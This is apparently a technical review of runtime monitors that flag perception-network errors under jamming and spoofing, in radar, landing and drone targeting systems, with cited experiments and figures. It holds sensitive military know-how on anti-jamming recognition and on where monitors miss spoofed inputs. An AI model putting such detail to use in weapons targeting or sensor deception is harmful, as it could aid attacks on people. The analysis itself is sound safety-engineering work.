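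For two complex systems, multiplying the failure rates gives too low a figure. Some situations are harder than others, and one that defeats the first system is more likely to defeat the second, even if separate teams built them. But a very simple backup may have no dangerous design faults at all. Whether it has any depends on its design and not on the situation it meets, so here multiplication is legitimate:

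$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that the complex system fails on a demand, and $p_B$ is the probability that the backup contains any fault that could make it fail. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the probability that the pair fails on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The bound assumes that both values are known, but in practice an assessor's doubts about one are often linked to doubts about the other. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, also discusses this difficulty.

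Littlewood and Rushby's argument is hard to apply with a neural network as the complex system and a simple monitor as the backup. They require the backup to be "perfect", meaning that it never fails dangerously, which is more than meeting its written requirements. Engineers can prove that a monitor rejects every image above a certain brightness, but not that the network reads every darker image correctly. Only experiments can show how well a simple rule matches the network's errors.

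### Checks before the network runs

The simplest monitors reuse warnings from conventional equipment. A radar's noise estimate, a receiver's gain or a camera's count of saturated pixels indicates how much interference has reached the sensor, and software can withhold the input from the network when the reading passes a limit. Ferreira and colleagues consider such checks good at recognising sensor defects, poor light and bad weather, but poor at detecting subtler changes, such as an unfamiliar object in a sharp picture.

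An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, may do better on unfamiliar objects. A large rebuilding error triggers the alarm. But an autoencoder is also a trained network, so engineers can't verify it as they can a brightness limit, and it may generalise differently from the network it monitors.

A signal-quality check also has to measure the signal before any normalisation removes its level. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the October 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data. The aircraft had no differently designed backup for that algorithm. If two channels share sensor processing, a fault in it can make both fail, however different their later stages are.

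Other rules check the situation instead of the signal. Engineers specify the conditions in which the network is meant to work, such as a range of distances, angles or times of day, and the monitor rejects everything outside them. These conditions are usually simple limits on a few measured quantities, so engineers can verify and certify them. But the monitor needs trustworthy measurements. A camera that guides an aircraft to the runway is most useful when GPS is jammed, but a monitor that relies on GPS for the aircraft's position stops working then. If GPS is spoofed, the monitor checks the wrong position.

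### Three monitors on a runway detector

To compare monitors, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures. Let $R_f(x)$ be the safety score that a machine collects over the rest of its mission after network $f$ processes input $x$. Let $R_{f,m}(x)$ be the score with monitor $m$ added, and $R_{f^*}(x)$ the score with a network that is always right. Then, averaging over all inputs,

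$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\,[R_{f,m} - R_f], \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\,[R_{f^*} - R_{f,m}].$$

The safety gain from a monitor and the hazard that remains with it in place add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network. Safety gain can be negative, because rejecting a correct answer is sometimes dangerous. Availability cost is how much the monitor lowers a separate score for mission progress.

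Few researchers can calculate how the rest of a mission would go, so most count the network's answers instead. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer. Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to cars. These simplified measures treat every rejection as safe, which is doubtful for an aircraft 150 metres from the runway.

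Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used the simplified measures in an unusually direct comparison. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, to find the runway in synthetic images of landings, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box or placed its box too inaccurately.

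One monitor checked operating conditions. It accepted an image only if the aircraft was inside a cone-shaped approach path, at most 3 nautical miles out and on a glide angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with further limits on its sideways position and attitude. Another measured four image statistics (brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected an image if any of them was extreme compared with the training set. The last monitor checked the detector's logits and rejected detections whose values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

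On the uncorrupted test set, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images. The last column below follows from the other figures.

| Monitor | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Logits | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

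Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105 by rejecting 41% of all images. That is only slightly more than rejecting 41% at random, which would have cut the hazard to about 0.12. The two monitors outside the network did little better than chance at picking out its errors. The logits monitor was clearly better, since 38% of the answers it rejected were wrong. On ordinary images, then, this experiment favours a monitor that reads the network over one outside it.

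Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. They left out the operating-conditions monitor, because changing an image does not change the aircraft's recorded position. The table gives percentages of all images.

| Corruption and strength | Detector wrong | Image statistics: errors missed | Image statistics: right answers rejected | Logits: errors missed | Logits: right answers rejected |
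|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, weak | 28.1 | 4.3 | 57.2 | 21.5 | 8.5 |
| Brightness, medium | 45.1 | 0.5 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 9.0 |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5 | 0 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 9.8 |
| Defocus blur, weak | 24.6 | 17.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 8.2 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 0 | 57.9 | 32.7 | 11.6 |
| Defocus blur, strong | 61.6 | 0 | 38.4 | 48.6 | 15.4 |
| Fog, weak | 24.2 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
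| Fog, medium | 26.1 | 6.2 | 58.7 | 20.4 | 8.6 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, weak | 27.2 | 22.0 | 14.4 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| Frosted blur, strong | 40.7 | 12.4 | 43.3 | 32.4 | 10.4 |
| Gaussian noise, weak | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 | 28.0 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0 | 0 | 40.0 | 56.3 | 14.6 |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |

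Under the strongest noise, the closest condition here to jamming, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image-statistics monitor caught all of these errors. The logits monitor caught only about 6% of them (4.7% of all images) and rejected nearly half of the right answers, so it was more likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one. This is probably because it examines the boxes the detector draws, and a detector that loses the runway in noise may draw none.

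The image-statistics monitor got its perfect score by rejecting every image at that strength. Switching off the detector would have had the same effect. Rejecting everything may be right when four answers in five are wrong, but the monitor also rejected 99.8% of images under the weakest noise, where 68% of the answers were right, and about 94% of the right answers in the thickest fog. It measured how unusual each image was, without accounting for how much noise or fog the detector could handle. Ferreira and colleagues call the independence of input monitors a "double-edged sword" for this reason. Engineers could measure the detector's error rate at each noise level and set the monitor's limit accordingly. The rule would stay simple, but they would have to repeat the tests for every new detector.

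Frosted blur shows the opposite failure. At medium strength it nearly doubled the detector's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the image-statistics monitor rejected 19.4% of images, almost the same as the 19.1% without corruption. The blur hardly changed the monitor's four statistics, and the residual hazard was 0.327. Adding the logits monitor reduced the hazard to 0.275, so the two monitors together still missed most of the errors.

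Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate on corrupted images is acceptable because such images are rare. This is reasonable for fog and faulty cameras, but a jammer operator decides how often interference occurs. Dario and colleagues also concede that the monitors leave availability too low for safety-critical systems. Their experiment doesn't settle the wider dispute about where to put the alarm, because the logits monitor is a simple add-on and they did not test ensembles or a detector trained to express uncertainty. As Guerin and colleagues stress, results for a monitor apply only to the network and operating conditions tested.

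### Checking a network's positions against geometry

An external check can be more precise when the network outputs positions, because geometry limits which positions can occur together. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to mark the four corners of a runway in an image and estimate the likely error of each coordinate. Their software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the marks, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares these points with the marks. RAIM applies the same residual test to satellite measurements.

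Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude are six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain for the test, as with six satellites. With the same threshold of 23 and a stated error of 1 pixel for every coordinate, the alarm goes off only when the residual vector is longer than 4.8 pixels.

In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits two correct corners and two that are wrong by that much, so the residuals were large. Valentin and colleagues simulated the same mistake on the rest of their validation images, and the test clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. A classifier's output can't be checked this way, because a label such as "tank" contains no geometry to test.

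The test is only partly outside the network, however, because it uses the network's own error estimates. If the network outputs an estimate of 3 pixels instead of 1, the limit rises from 4.8 to 14.4 pixels, and the test misses larger mistakes.

Protection levels make up for some of this. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculated bounds on the position error that remain valid when the residual test misses a fault. They simulated an aircraft 1 kilometre from a runway 3 kilometres long. The bound on the distance along the approach was more than 400 metres with the runway's four corners, and about 32 metres with 20 points along its edges. At 2 kilometres, with four corners, supplying the aircraft's attitude from another instrument reduced the bound from more than 700 metres to less than 140.

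The bound is proportional to the pixel error that the network reports. Suppose the landing can tolerate an error of 50 metres and the network marks 20 points. If jamming triples the pixel error and the reported error triples with it, the bound rises from 32 to 96 metres and the system is flagged as unavailable. The camera then has a proper integrity alarm, but it depends on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty.

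Bruvik and colleagues also had to assume how often the network marks a point wrongly. They chose one in 10,000, independently for each point. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but nobody has comparable records for networks. Independence is a doubtful assumption too, because fog, glare and noise affect many points at once. With four corners, the method can monitor only one faulty corner at a time.

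The residual test cannot detect errors that agree with one another, for the same reason that it cannot detect a consistent false GPS signal. If the network marks all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the marks fit perfectly, and the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the runways.

### When a second sensor is a real check

Another sensor could expose the parallel-runway mistake, provided its position estimate did not come from the same image. This check can fail if one cause misleads both sensors. Spoofing can mislead two GPS receivers at once, as happened on the business jet over southern Turkey. A laser that saturates a camera doesn't affect a radar, so comparing the two can reveal the camera's error.

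Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a network's labelled image with lidar measurements, or that use a second camera to find objects the first detector missed. They consider such checks powerful for tasks that involve geometry, but simple sensors can't check a pure classification. For example, a lidar can confirm that a vehicle-sized object is 40 metres away, but generally not that the network was right to label it a tank instead of a bus.

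A second sensor also doesn't help if the software merges the two sensors' data in a way that hides their disagreement. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth, by corrupting one sensor at a time in recordings of real driving. Heavy Gaussian blur on the front camera's images cut the average precision of CRN, one of the object detectors, by 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it by 3%. For a depth estimator called Cam&mmWave, the same blur multiplied the average error by five, while removing the radar points raised it by less than 3%.

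Zhou and colleagues interpret the small effect of radar faults as robustness, which is fair for accuracy. For an alarm it is a bad sign, because a system that barely responds to losing most of its radar data isn't using the radar to check the camera. They explain that such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match. If blur hides a car from the camera, the car's radar echo may match none of the proposed objects, and the software then discards the best evidence that the camera missed the car.

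The radar data in these recordings were sparse, so a system with a better radar might rely less on the camera. But the blur figures may understate the harm. CRN's precision levelled off at about 0.35 under most of the strong camera attacks, perhaps because the cameras facing other directions still worked.

The remedy is to compare the sensors before merging them. For a camera and a radar that measure distances $d_c$ and $d_r$ to the same point, with uncertainties $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, Zhou and colleagues suggest a disagreement score of roughly

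$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r}.$$

If the camera gives 40 metres with an uncertainty of 4 and the radar gives 25 metres with an uncertainty of 1, the score is 3. The software could then reduce the weight of the less reliable sensor or switch to the other one. Zhou and colleagues did not test this proposal, and the score shows only that the sensors disagree, not which one is wrong.

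### Consistency over time, and false signals that look normal

Earlier measurements can help determine which sensor to trust. The software predicts the current scene from the previous frames and the vehicle's own motion. If the radar matches the prediction and the camera doesn't, the camera is more likely to be wrong.

The same idea works with a single sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an alarm when an object flickers in and out of successive video frames, and another that learns the normal box sizes for each part of the image. Real cars don't vanish between two frames, so a flicker rule might have helped in the *PaniCar* test, where a detector stopped reporting a parked car in full view. But checking for consistency over time can't catch a steady error, such as a network labeling a bus as a tank in every frame.

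The most serious objection to external alarms is that they can miss spoofing. A false echo of normal strength passes signal-quality checks, and so does a picture of a decoy if its brightness and edges are ordinary. Operating-condition limits catch only the false signals that imply an impossible or forbidden situation.

The objection also applies to the network's own uncertainty, which a clear false echo may not raise either. An external monitor can at least use a measurement that the spoofer doesn't control. For example, a transmitter that creates a false aircraft on a radar screen doesn't create one in a camera image. To deceive both sensors, the spoofer needs a second deception that matches the first in position and motion.

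This works only if the camera can see the place where the aircraft should be. In fog, a camera shows an empty sky whether or not the aircraft is real. The monitor also needs a signal-quality check on the camera so that it treats an obscured view as missing evidence rather than as a contradiction. The Patriot's rules did not treat the Tornado's missing transponder reply as missing evidence.

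## The case for training the network to work through jamming

Under the strongest noise in the runway experiment, the image-statistics monitor worked only by rejecting every image. A weapon that rejects all its sensor data under jamming is useless whenever an opponent switches on a jammer. The alternative is to train the network on jammed and noisy data until it usually answers correctly despite the interference. This can work well while the data still contain information about the target, but without that information a network that has to answer can only guess.

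### Why recognition is moving on board

Russian jammers in Ukraine disrupt drones' radio signals, making the drones veer off course or crash, according to Fortune (2025). Many American drone models have failed there. The US company Shield AI spent eight months of 2024 reworking its V-BAT surveillance drone before the drone passed Ukrainian jamming tests.

Another response is to depend less on the radio link. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that people still fly by hand, with a neural network that recognises objects and steers the last stretch to the target.

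A Swedish trial in January 2026 went further. Scaleout's software, running on a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and directed the drone to strike it. *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that people set the limits of the mission and started it, and that a pilot stood by but never intervened. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises full autonomy without continuous radio links, but the link stayed up throughout the trial, so the strike did not show how the drone behaves without one.

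The reports from Ukraine describe jamming of a drone's control radio, which leaves its camera working. They are a reason to put recognition on board, but not evidence that it still works when there is interference with the sensor. They do make that question more pressing, because a drone without a link has no operator who might notice that the image is degraded.

### Finding a target that no single cell reveals

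A CFAR detector tests one radar cell at a time, so it misses a target whose energy is spread thinly over many cells. For a fluctuating target and a known noise level, the chance of detection at one false alarm in a million is

$$P_D = e^{-13.8/(1 + \text{SNR})}.$$

Suppose an aircraft's echo covers 100 range cells, and its power in each cell is a quarter of the noise power. The chance of detecting it in any one cell is about 0.002%. If the exact shape of the echo is known, the software can weight the cells to match it and add them, as a satellite receiver does with its known code. The sum has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 × 0.25, or 25, which raises the chance of detection to 59%.

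An aircraft's echo changes with the viewing angle, and engineers can't write a template for every type of aircraft at every angle. A network can learn from examples how echoes vary and how they differ from jamming. This is the best technical reason to expect learned perception to find targets that a power threshold misses.

### Training on simulated interference

The examples usually come from simulation, which lets researchers add any amount of interference to an echo and still know the correct answer. (Noise added to radar images during training serves the same purpose.)

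Jia, Xiao and colleagues (*AWSPNet*, 2025) simulated a radar that receives either an echo from a simple target or one of ten kinds of deceptive jamming. Their network works on the raw signal, before the usual step that compresses each pulse into a peak. They argue that this step makes false targets look like real ones. Fixed filters extract features from the signal, an image network pre-trained on other data refines them, and the software picks the class whose average features are closest.

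The choice of training data made a large difference to the network's accuracy. The table gives the percentage of signals it classified correctly at four signal-to-noise ratios.

| Training data | −6 dB | −3 dB | 0 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB only | 52.4 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.9 |
| −6 dB only | 82.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 50.1 |
| Mixed noise levels | 90.5 | 94.3 | 95.8 | 95.0 |

Mixed training raised accuracy at −6 dB from 52% to 90%, and it beat training on −6 dB signals alone. The network trained only on −6 dB signals did worse as the signal got clearer, which shows how closely a network can adapt to one level of interference. But mixed training also raised the error rate on the clearest signals from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 20, and a radar that is seldom jammed would make most of its errors on those signals.

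Jia and colleagues also tested the network on clutter, meaning unwanted echoes from the ground or sea, which was absent from its training. In simulations with one target, two jammers and strong clutter, the software still found the target at signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to 10 dB. The results are plots of example scenes, with no accuracy figure. Clutter is also a mild test of generalisation, since nobody designs it to resemble a target.

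In the same plots, the network classified a jammer as the target with a probability of 1.0 at some positions. Jia and colleagues removed these errors by adding up the probabilities over the length of a radar pulse. This worked because a real target fills the whole pulse length, while the errors were isolated. The summing works like an external monitor, and it would not remove an error that persisted for a full pulse.

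No calibration figures are reported. The classifier's confidence comes from a softmax over the negative squared distances between the signal's features and the class averages. A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so the confidence can stay high for a signal that resembles none of the classes.

### Recognising the target and the jamming together

*JointHRRP-Net* addresses a harder task, which is to name the type of aircraft while up to four kinds of jamming overlap its echo. The input is a range profile, a list of echo strengths along the radar's line of sight. A short encoder turns it into features, and two further layers produce one set of features for the target, $Z_{\text{tar}}$, and one for the jamming, $Z_{\text{jam}}$. The network then multiplies each feature channel by a factor between 0 and 1. For the target, the factor is

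$$M_{\text{tar}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(Z_{\text{tar}},\, Z_{\text{tar}} + Z_{\text{jam}})}{\operatorname{var}(Z_{\text{tar}} + Z_{\text{jam}})},$$

clipped to that range. If the two sets are uncorrelated in some channel and have variances of 1 for the target and 9 for the jamming, the factor is 0.1 for the target and 0.9 for the jamming. The channel then contributes little to the recognition of the aircraft.

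The network uses the filtered features to reconstruct separate profiles of the target and the jamming, and training compares each with the true profile. This comparison requires simulated data, because a recording of a jammed echo contains only the sum of the two. One output layer applies softmax to the aircraft types, and another gives each kind of jamming its own probability, so the network can detect several kinds at once.

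On simulated echoes from twelve aircraft, the network identified the correct one 94.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the best earlier design trained on the same data. Without the separation step, accuracy was 89.4%. Removing the layer that relates distant parts of the profile lowered it further, to 83.4%, so that layer contributed more than the separation step did.

In the hardest test, the signal-to-noise ratio and the signal-to-jamming ratio were both −10 dB, so the noise and the jamming each had ten times the energy of the echo. The network correctly identified about 76% of the aircraft, compared with 8% for guessing. It identified the exact combination of jamming types about 92% of the time.

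These ratios are less extreme than they sound because they compare total energy over the whole profile. If the noise fills 1,000 range cells and the echo only 10, the echo in each of those 10 cells is still ten times as strong as the noise there, and a conventional detector might well find some of them. Every sample also contained an aircraft, so the network never had to decide whether one was there. Neither *JointHRRP-Net* nor Jia and colleagues ran a conventional detector on the same data, so the claim that networks find targets where such detectors find nothing is plausible but untested here.

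A second experiment used measured echoes from three aircraft, with simulated jamming and noise added. The network was right 96.3% of the time, only one percentage point better than a much smaller earlier network. Neither study used recordings of real jamming. *JointHRRP-Net* reports accuracy and how well the network rejected unknown aircraft, but not whether the network's confidence matched its accuracy.

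### The jamming output as an alarm

A network that identifies the jamming as well as the target can warn that its input is jammed, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. This warning can still be correct when the target output is wrong. In the hardest test, the jamming output was right more often than the target output. *JointHRRP-Net* gives a good reason for this: jammers produce their signals by fixed rules, so the patterns are regular, while an aircraft's profile varies with the viewing angle. Stronger jamming is also easier to recognise.

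But like any jamming detector, this alarm would also reject correct answers, which made up 76% of the total in the hardest test. Setting a limit based on the network's error rate at each jamming strength would require the ratio of jamming to target. The separated profiles can't be relied on for that ratio because the training loss ignores their scale, so a reconstructed echo can have the right shape but the wrong strength.

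The false alarm rate is also unknown, because every training and test sample contained at least one kind of jamming and nobody measured the jamming output on a clean echo. The output could in principle indicate that there is no jamming by giving all four kinds a low probability. But an unfamiliar kind of jamming might also produce low probabilities for all four, and the alarm would then stay off.

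### What training cannot restore

Some deceptive jamming starts as a copy of the real echo and gradually moves away from it, so the radar's tracker follows the copy. Jia and colleagues note that the two are essentially identical at the start, and that a radar generally can't tell them apart. More training data would not help, because the same input would sometimes be labeled "target" and sometimes "jamming".

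Noise has a similar effect, but by degrees. Let $I$ be the information, in bits, that a measurement contains about which of $K$ equally common classes is present. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits the error rate $e$ of any method that uses only this measurement:

$$H(e) + e \log_2 (K - 1) \ge \log_2 K - I,$$

where $H(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $e$. For twelve aircraft, $\log_2 K$ is 3.58 bits. If the measurement contains one bit, no network can be right more than 54% of the time. If it contains none, the limit is one in twelve.

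The inequality also gives the minimum information needed to reach a given accuracy. Since *JointHRRP-Net* identified 76% of the aircraft in its hardest test, those profiles must still have contained at least 1.96 bits, more than half of what a perfect identification needs. The result is good evidence that a network can use the information that jamming leaves behind, but it does not show how a network behaves when none is left.

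Ordinary training has a definite answer for that case. If an unreadable echo belongs to class $i$ with frequency $\pi_i$ in the training data, the average cross-entropy loss on such echoes is

$$-\sum_i \pi_i \ln p_i ,$$

which is smallest when every $p_i$ equals $\pi_i$. The ideal network falls back on the class frequencies. With twelve equally common aircraft, its confidence would drop to 8%, a clear warning. But if 90% of the unreadable training echoes came from tanks, the best possible output is "tank" with 90% confidence. In a place where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, that answer would be wrong 99% of the time.

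Letting the network abstain changes how it handles a weak measurement. Suppose a sensor reading averages +2 for a tank and −2 for a truck, the two are equally common, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the penalty for no answer, the best rule is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds 90%. The table compares this rule with one that always picks the more likely vehicle.

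| Noise power | Always answers: wrong | Can abstain: right | Can abstain: wrong | Can abstain: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 92.7% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 46.1% | 1.8% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 42.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Abstaining adds no information. At a noise power of 4, it prevents most of the errors but also withholds 38 percentage points of correct answers, a large loss of availability. At a noise power of 100, the network that always answers is right 58% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

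The table assumes the software has the correct noise level. Suppose instead that it learned its probabilities at a noise power of 1, and a jammer then raises the power to 100. The readings scatter far beyond +2 and −2, and the software treats these large values as strong evidence. It abstains on only 4% of inputs and is wrong on 40%. An abstain option therefore needs either training on interference or a separate measurement of the noise. This is perhaps the best reason to train on jammed data even when the target cannot be recovered.

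Once the information is gone, only a new measurement can recover it. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion*, one network recognises the type of jamming, and a second uses that result and readings from a passive receiver to choose the frequencies of the radar's next pulses. The training reward is 30 when those frequencies avoid the jamming and −100 when the jamming covers them completely. However, the recognition network's three classes are all types of jamming, so the network must still output one of them after the jammer switches off.

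## Does an unusual input mean a wrong answer?

An unusual input often doesn't mean a wrong answer. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures how much an input differs from the training data, but a weapon needs a measure of whether the network's answer is wrong. An unusual input does indicate a wrong answer when noise has wiped out the signal. Under partial jamming, however, it can still contain enough information for a right answer, and under spoofing, a false input can look ordinary.

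Engineers use OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection because, as Dario and colleagues explain, networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. That is true on average, but an alarm must classify inputs one at a time.

### Four combinations

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the answer can be right or wrong. Jamming and spoofing can produce all four combinations.

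| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A network trained on lightly jammed echoes receives another one and names the aircraft correctly. | A spoofer's false echo closely matches the training echoes of a real aircraft, and the network reports an aircraft. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A laser saturates part of an image, which never happened in training, but the vehicle is in the clear part and the network names it correctly. | A new kind of noise buries the echo of a truck, and the network reports a tank. |

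An OOD detector separates unusual inputs from usual ones (the rows of this table), while an error detector separates wrong answers from right ones (the columns). Even a perfect OOD detector rejects the correctly identified vehicle beside the laser spot, which reduces availability, and accepts the false echo, which adds to the residual hazard.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured the size of these two losses. They knew which test images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector by rejecting exactly those. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three sets showed new kinds of objects, three showed known objects with changed brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes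 computed to make a network fail. This gave 27 datasets, and testing two networks on each gave 54 tests.

The perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors on new kinds of objects, and an even smaller share on the corrupted images and the attacks.

In one example, a network classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. Suppose it receives 10,000 original photographs and 10,000 at factor 2. It makes 630 errors on the originals and 1,960 on the brightened ones. A detector that rejects exactly the brightened photographs catches 76% of the errors and misses the 630 on the originals, while 80% of the answers it rejects are right. At factor 4, it catches 91% of the errors, and 38% of the rejected answers are right.

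All the missed errors are on ordinary photographs, where the network would have made them without any jamming. The 93% figure is therefore a weaker objection to jamming alarms than it looks, because these alarms aren't meant to catch errors on clean data. The rejected right answers are a more serious problem, because an opponent who can make images look strange without making them unreadable can trigger these rejections at will.

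The example also shows that the label "unfamiliar" is arbitrary. Whoever builds the test has to decide whether a photograph at factor 2 still belongs to the training distribution, because the data don't settle it. Whether a network's answer to that photograph is wrong is a matter of fact, and it depends on the network. Two networks trained on the same photographs make different errors, even though the same inputs are unfamiliar to both.

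Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the task. The Outside-the-Box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. They recommend scoring monitors directly on errors, which requires only labelled test data and the network's answers. For jamming, the test data would be recordings of jammed targets whose identity is known.

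### Radar images of ten military vehicles

US Navy and Air Force researchers Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test on military targets in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 copies of one network design, each from different random starting values, on simulated radar images of ten vehicles. They then tested the networks on measured images of the same vehicles from the MSTAR collection.

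Adding noise to the training images made a very large difference. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the best results came from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, clipped to the same range, which alters an image severely. Without the noise, the networks identified only 11% to 26% of the measured vehicles, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing. With it, they identified 73% to 92%. (The researchers chose the noise level on some of these measured images, so the figures are probably a little flattering.)

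Their OOD detector used a nearest-neighbour score on the network's features, scaled to unit length. The reference images were simulated images with the noise added, and the threshold was the distance that 1% of them exceeded. The table gives results for four of the 50 networks, chosen to cover the range of accuracy.

| Test images | Network | Flagged as outliers | All images: right | Accepted images: right | Flagged images: right |
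|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without noise | A | 66.2% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| | B | 92.0% | 91.0% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| | C | 48.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| | D | 90.6% | 93.5% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Measured, similar angle | A | 30.2% | 69.0% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| | B | 30.3% | 79.9% | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| | C | 15.8% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 72.3% |
| | D | 32.1% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Measured, steeper angle | A | 87.7% | 26.3% | 35.7% | 25.0% |
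| | B | 88.6% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| | C | 81.6% | 44.7% | 71.4% | 38.7% |
| | D | 95.6% | 80.7% | 100% | 79.8% |

With network B, the detector flagged 92% of the clean simulated images, yet the network classified 91% of them correctly. It was more accurate on the flagged images than on the accepted ones, though only 107 images were accepted. The networks had trained on noisy images, so clean images were unfamiliar to them but easy to classify. Similarly, if a radar network is trained heavily on jamming, its OOD detector might raise an alarm when the jamming stops. Including clean images in both the training set and the reference set would probably prevent this, but the study did not test it.

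With Network A, the detector failed in the opposite way, by accepting images that the network got wrong. It flagged only 30% of the measured images. The network got 417 of the measured images (31%) wrong, and the detector had accepted 223 of those.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection cannot serve as a proxy for a network's performance. Their results across image types support this, since the detector flagged clean simulated images far more often than measured ones, yet all four networks were more accurate on the clean images. Among the measured images at the similar angle, however, every network was wrong more often on flagged images, and the detector caught about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many errors as rejecting the same number of images at random would have.

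The researchers also checked whether, across all 50 networks, accuracy rose with the share of images the detector accepted. They found a statistically significant correlation only for the measured images at the similar angle, and it was weak (0.36). This test compares networks with one another, but a weapon has only one network, so the relevant comparison is between images.

The test closest to jamming used 7,200 images of pure noise, and the detector flagged every one with all four networks. It flagged less than 2% of the images that contained both a simulated vehicle and heavy noise, and the networks classified 94% to 96% of those noisy vehicle images correctly. A jamming alarm should behave this way, accepting noisy images in which the vehicle is still readable and rejecting noise with no vehicle in it.

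This result calls for caution because the detector may have responded to the kind of noise instead of the missing vehicle. The pure noise followed a Rayleigh distribution, while the training noise was Gaussian. The researchers also did not test the range in between by raising the noise until the vehicle became unreadable, and a weapon's alarm would have to go off somewhere in that range.

### Why a classifier may not notice the unfamiliar

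Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not fix OOD detection as long as they come from an ordinary classifier, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its task did not require it to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the dogs' features fell almost entirely among the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

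To measure how much of the failure is unavoidable, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. They counted its remaining error as irreducible. For unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones, this error was above 5% even in their largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data.

In other cases the features did contain the difference, but the Mahalanobis distance gave it too little weight. When the researchers restricted the distance to the most useful directions in feature space, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions chosen for one set of images made detection worse on others.

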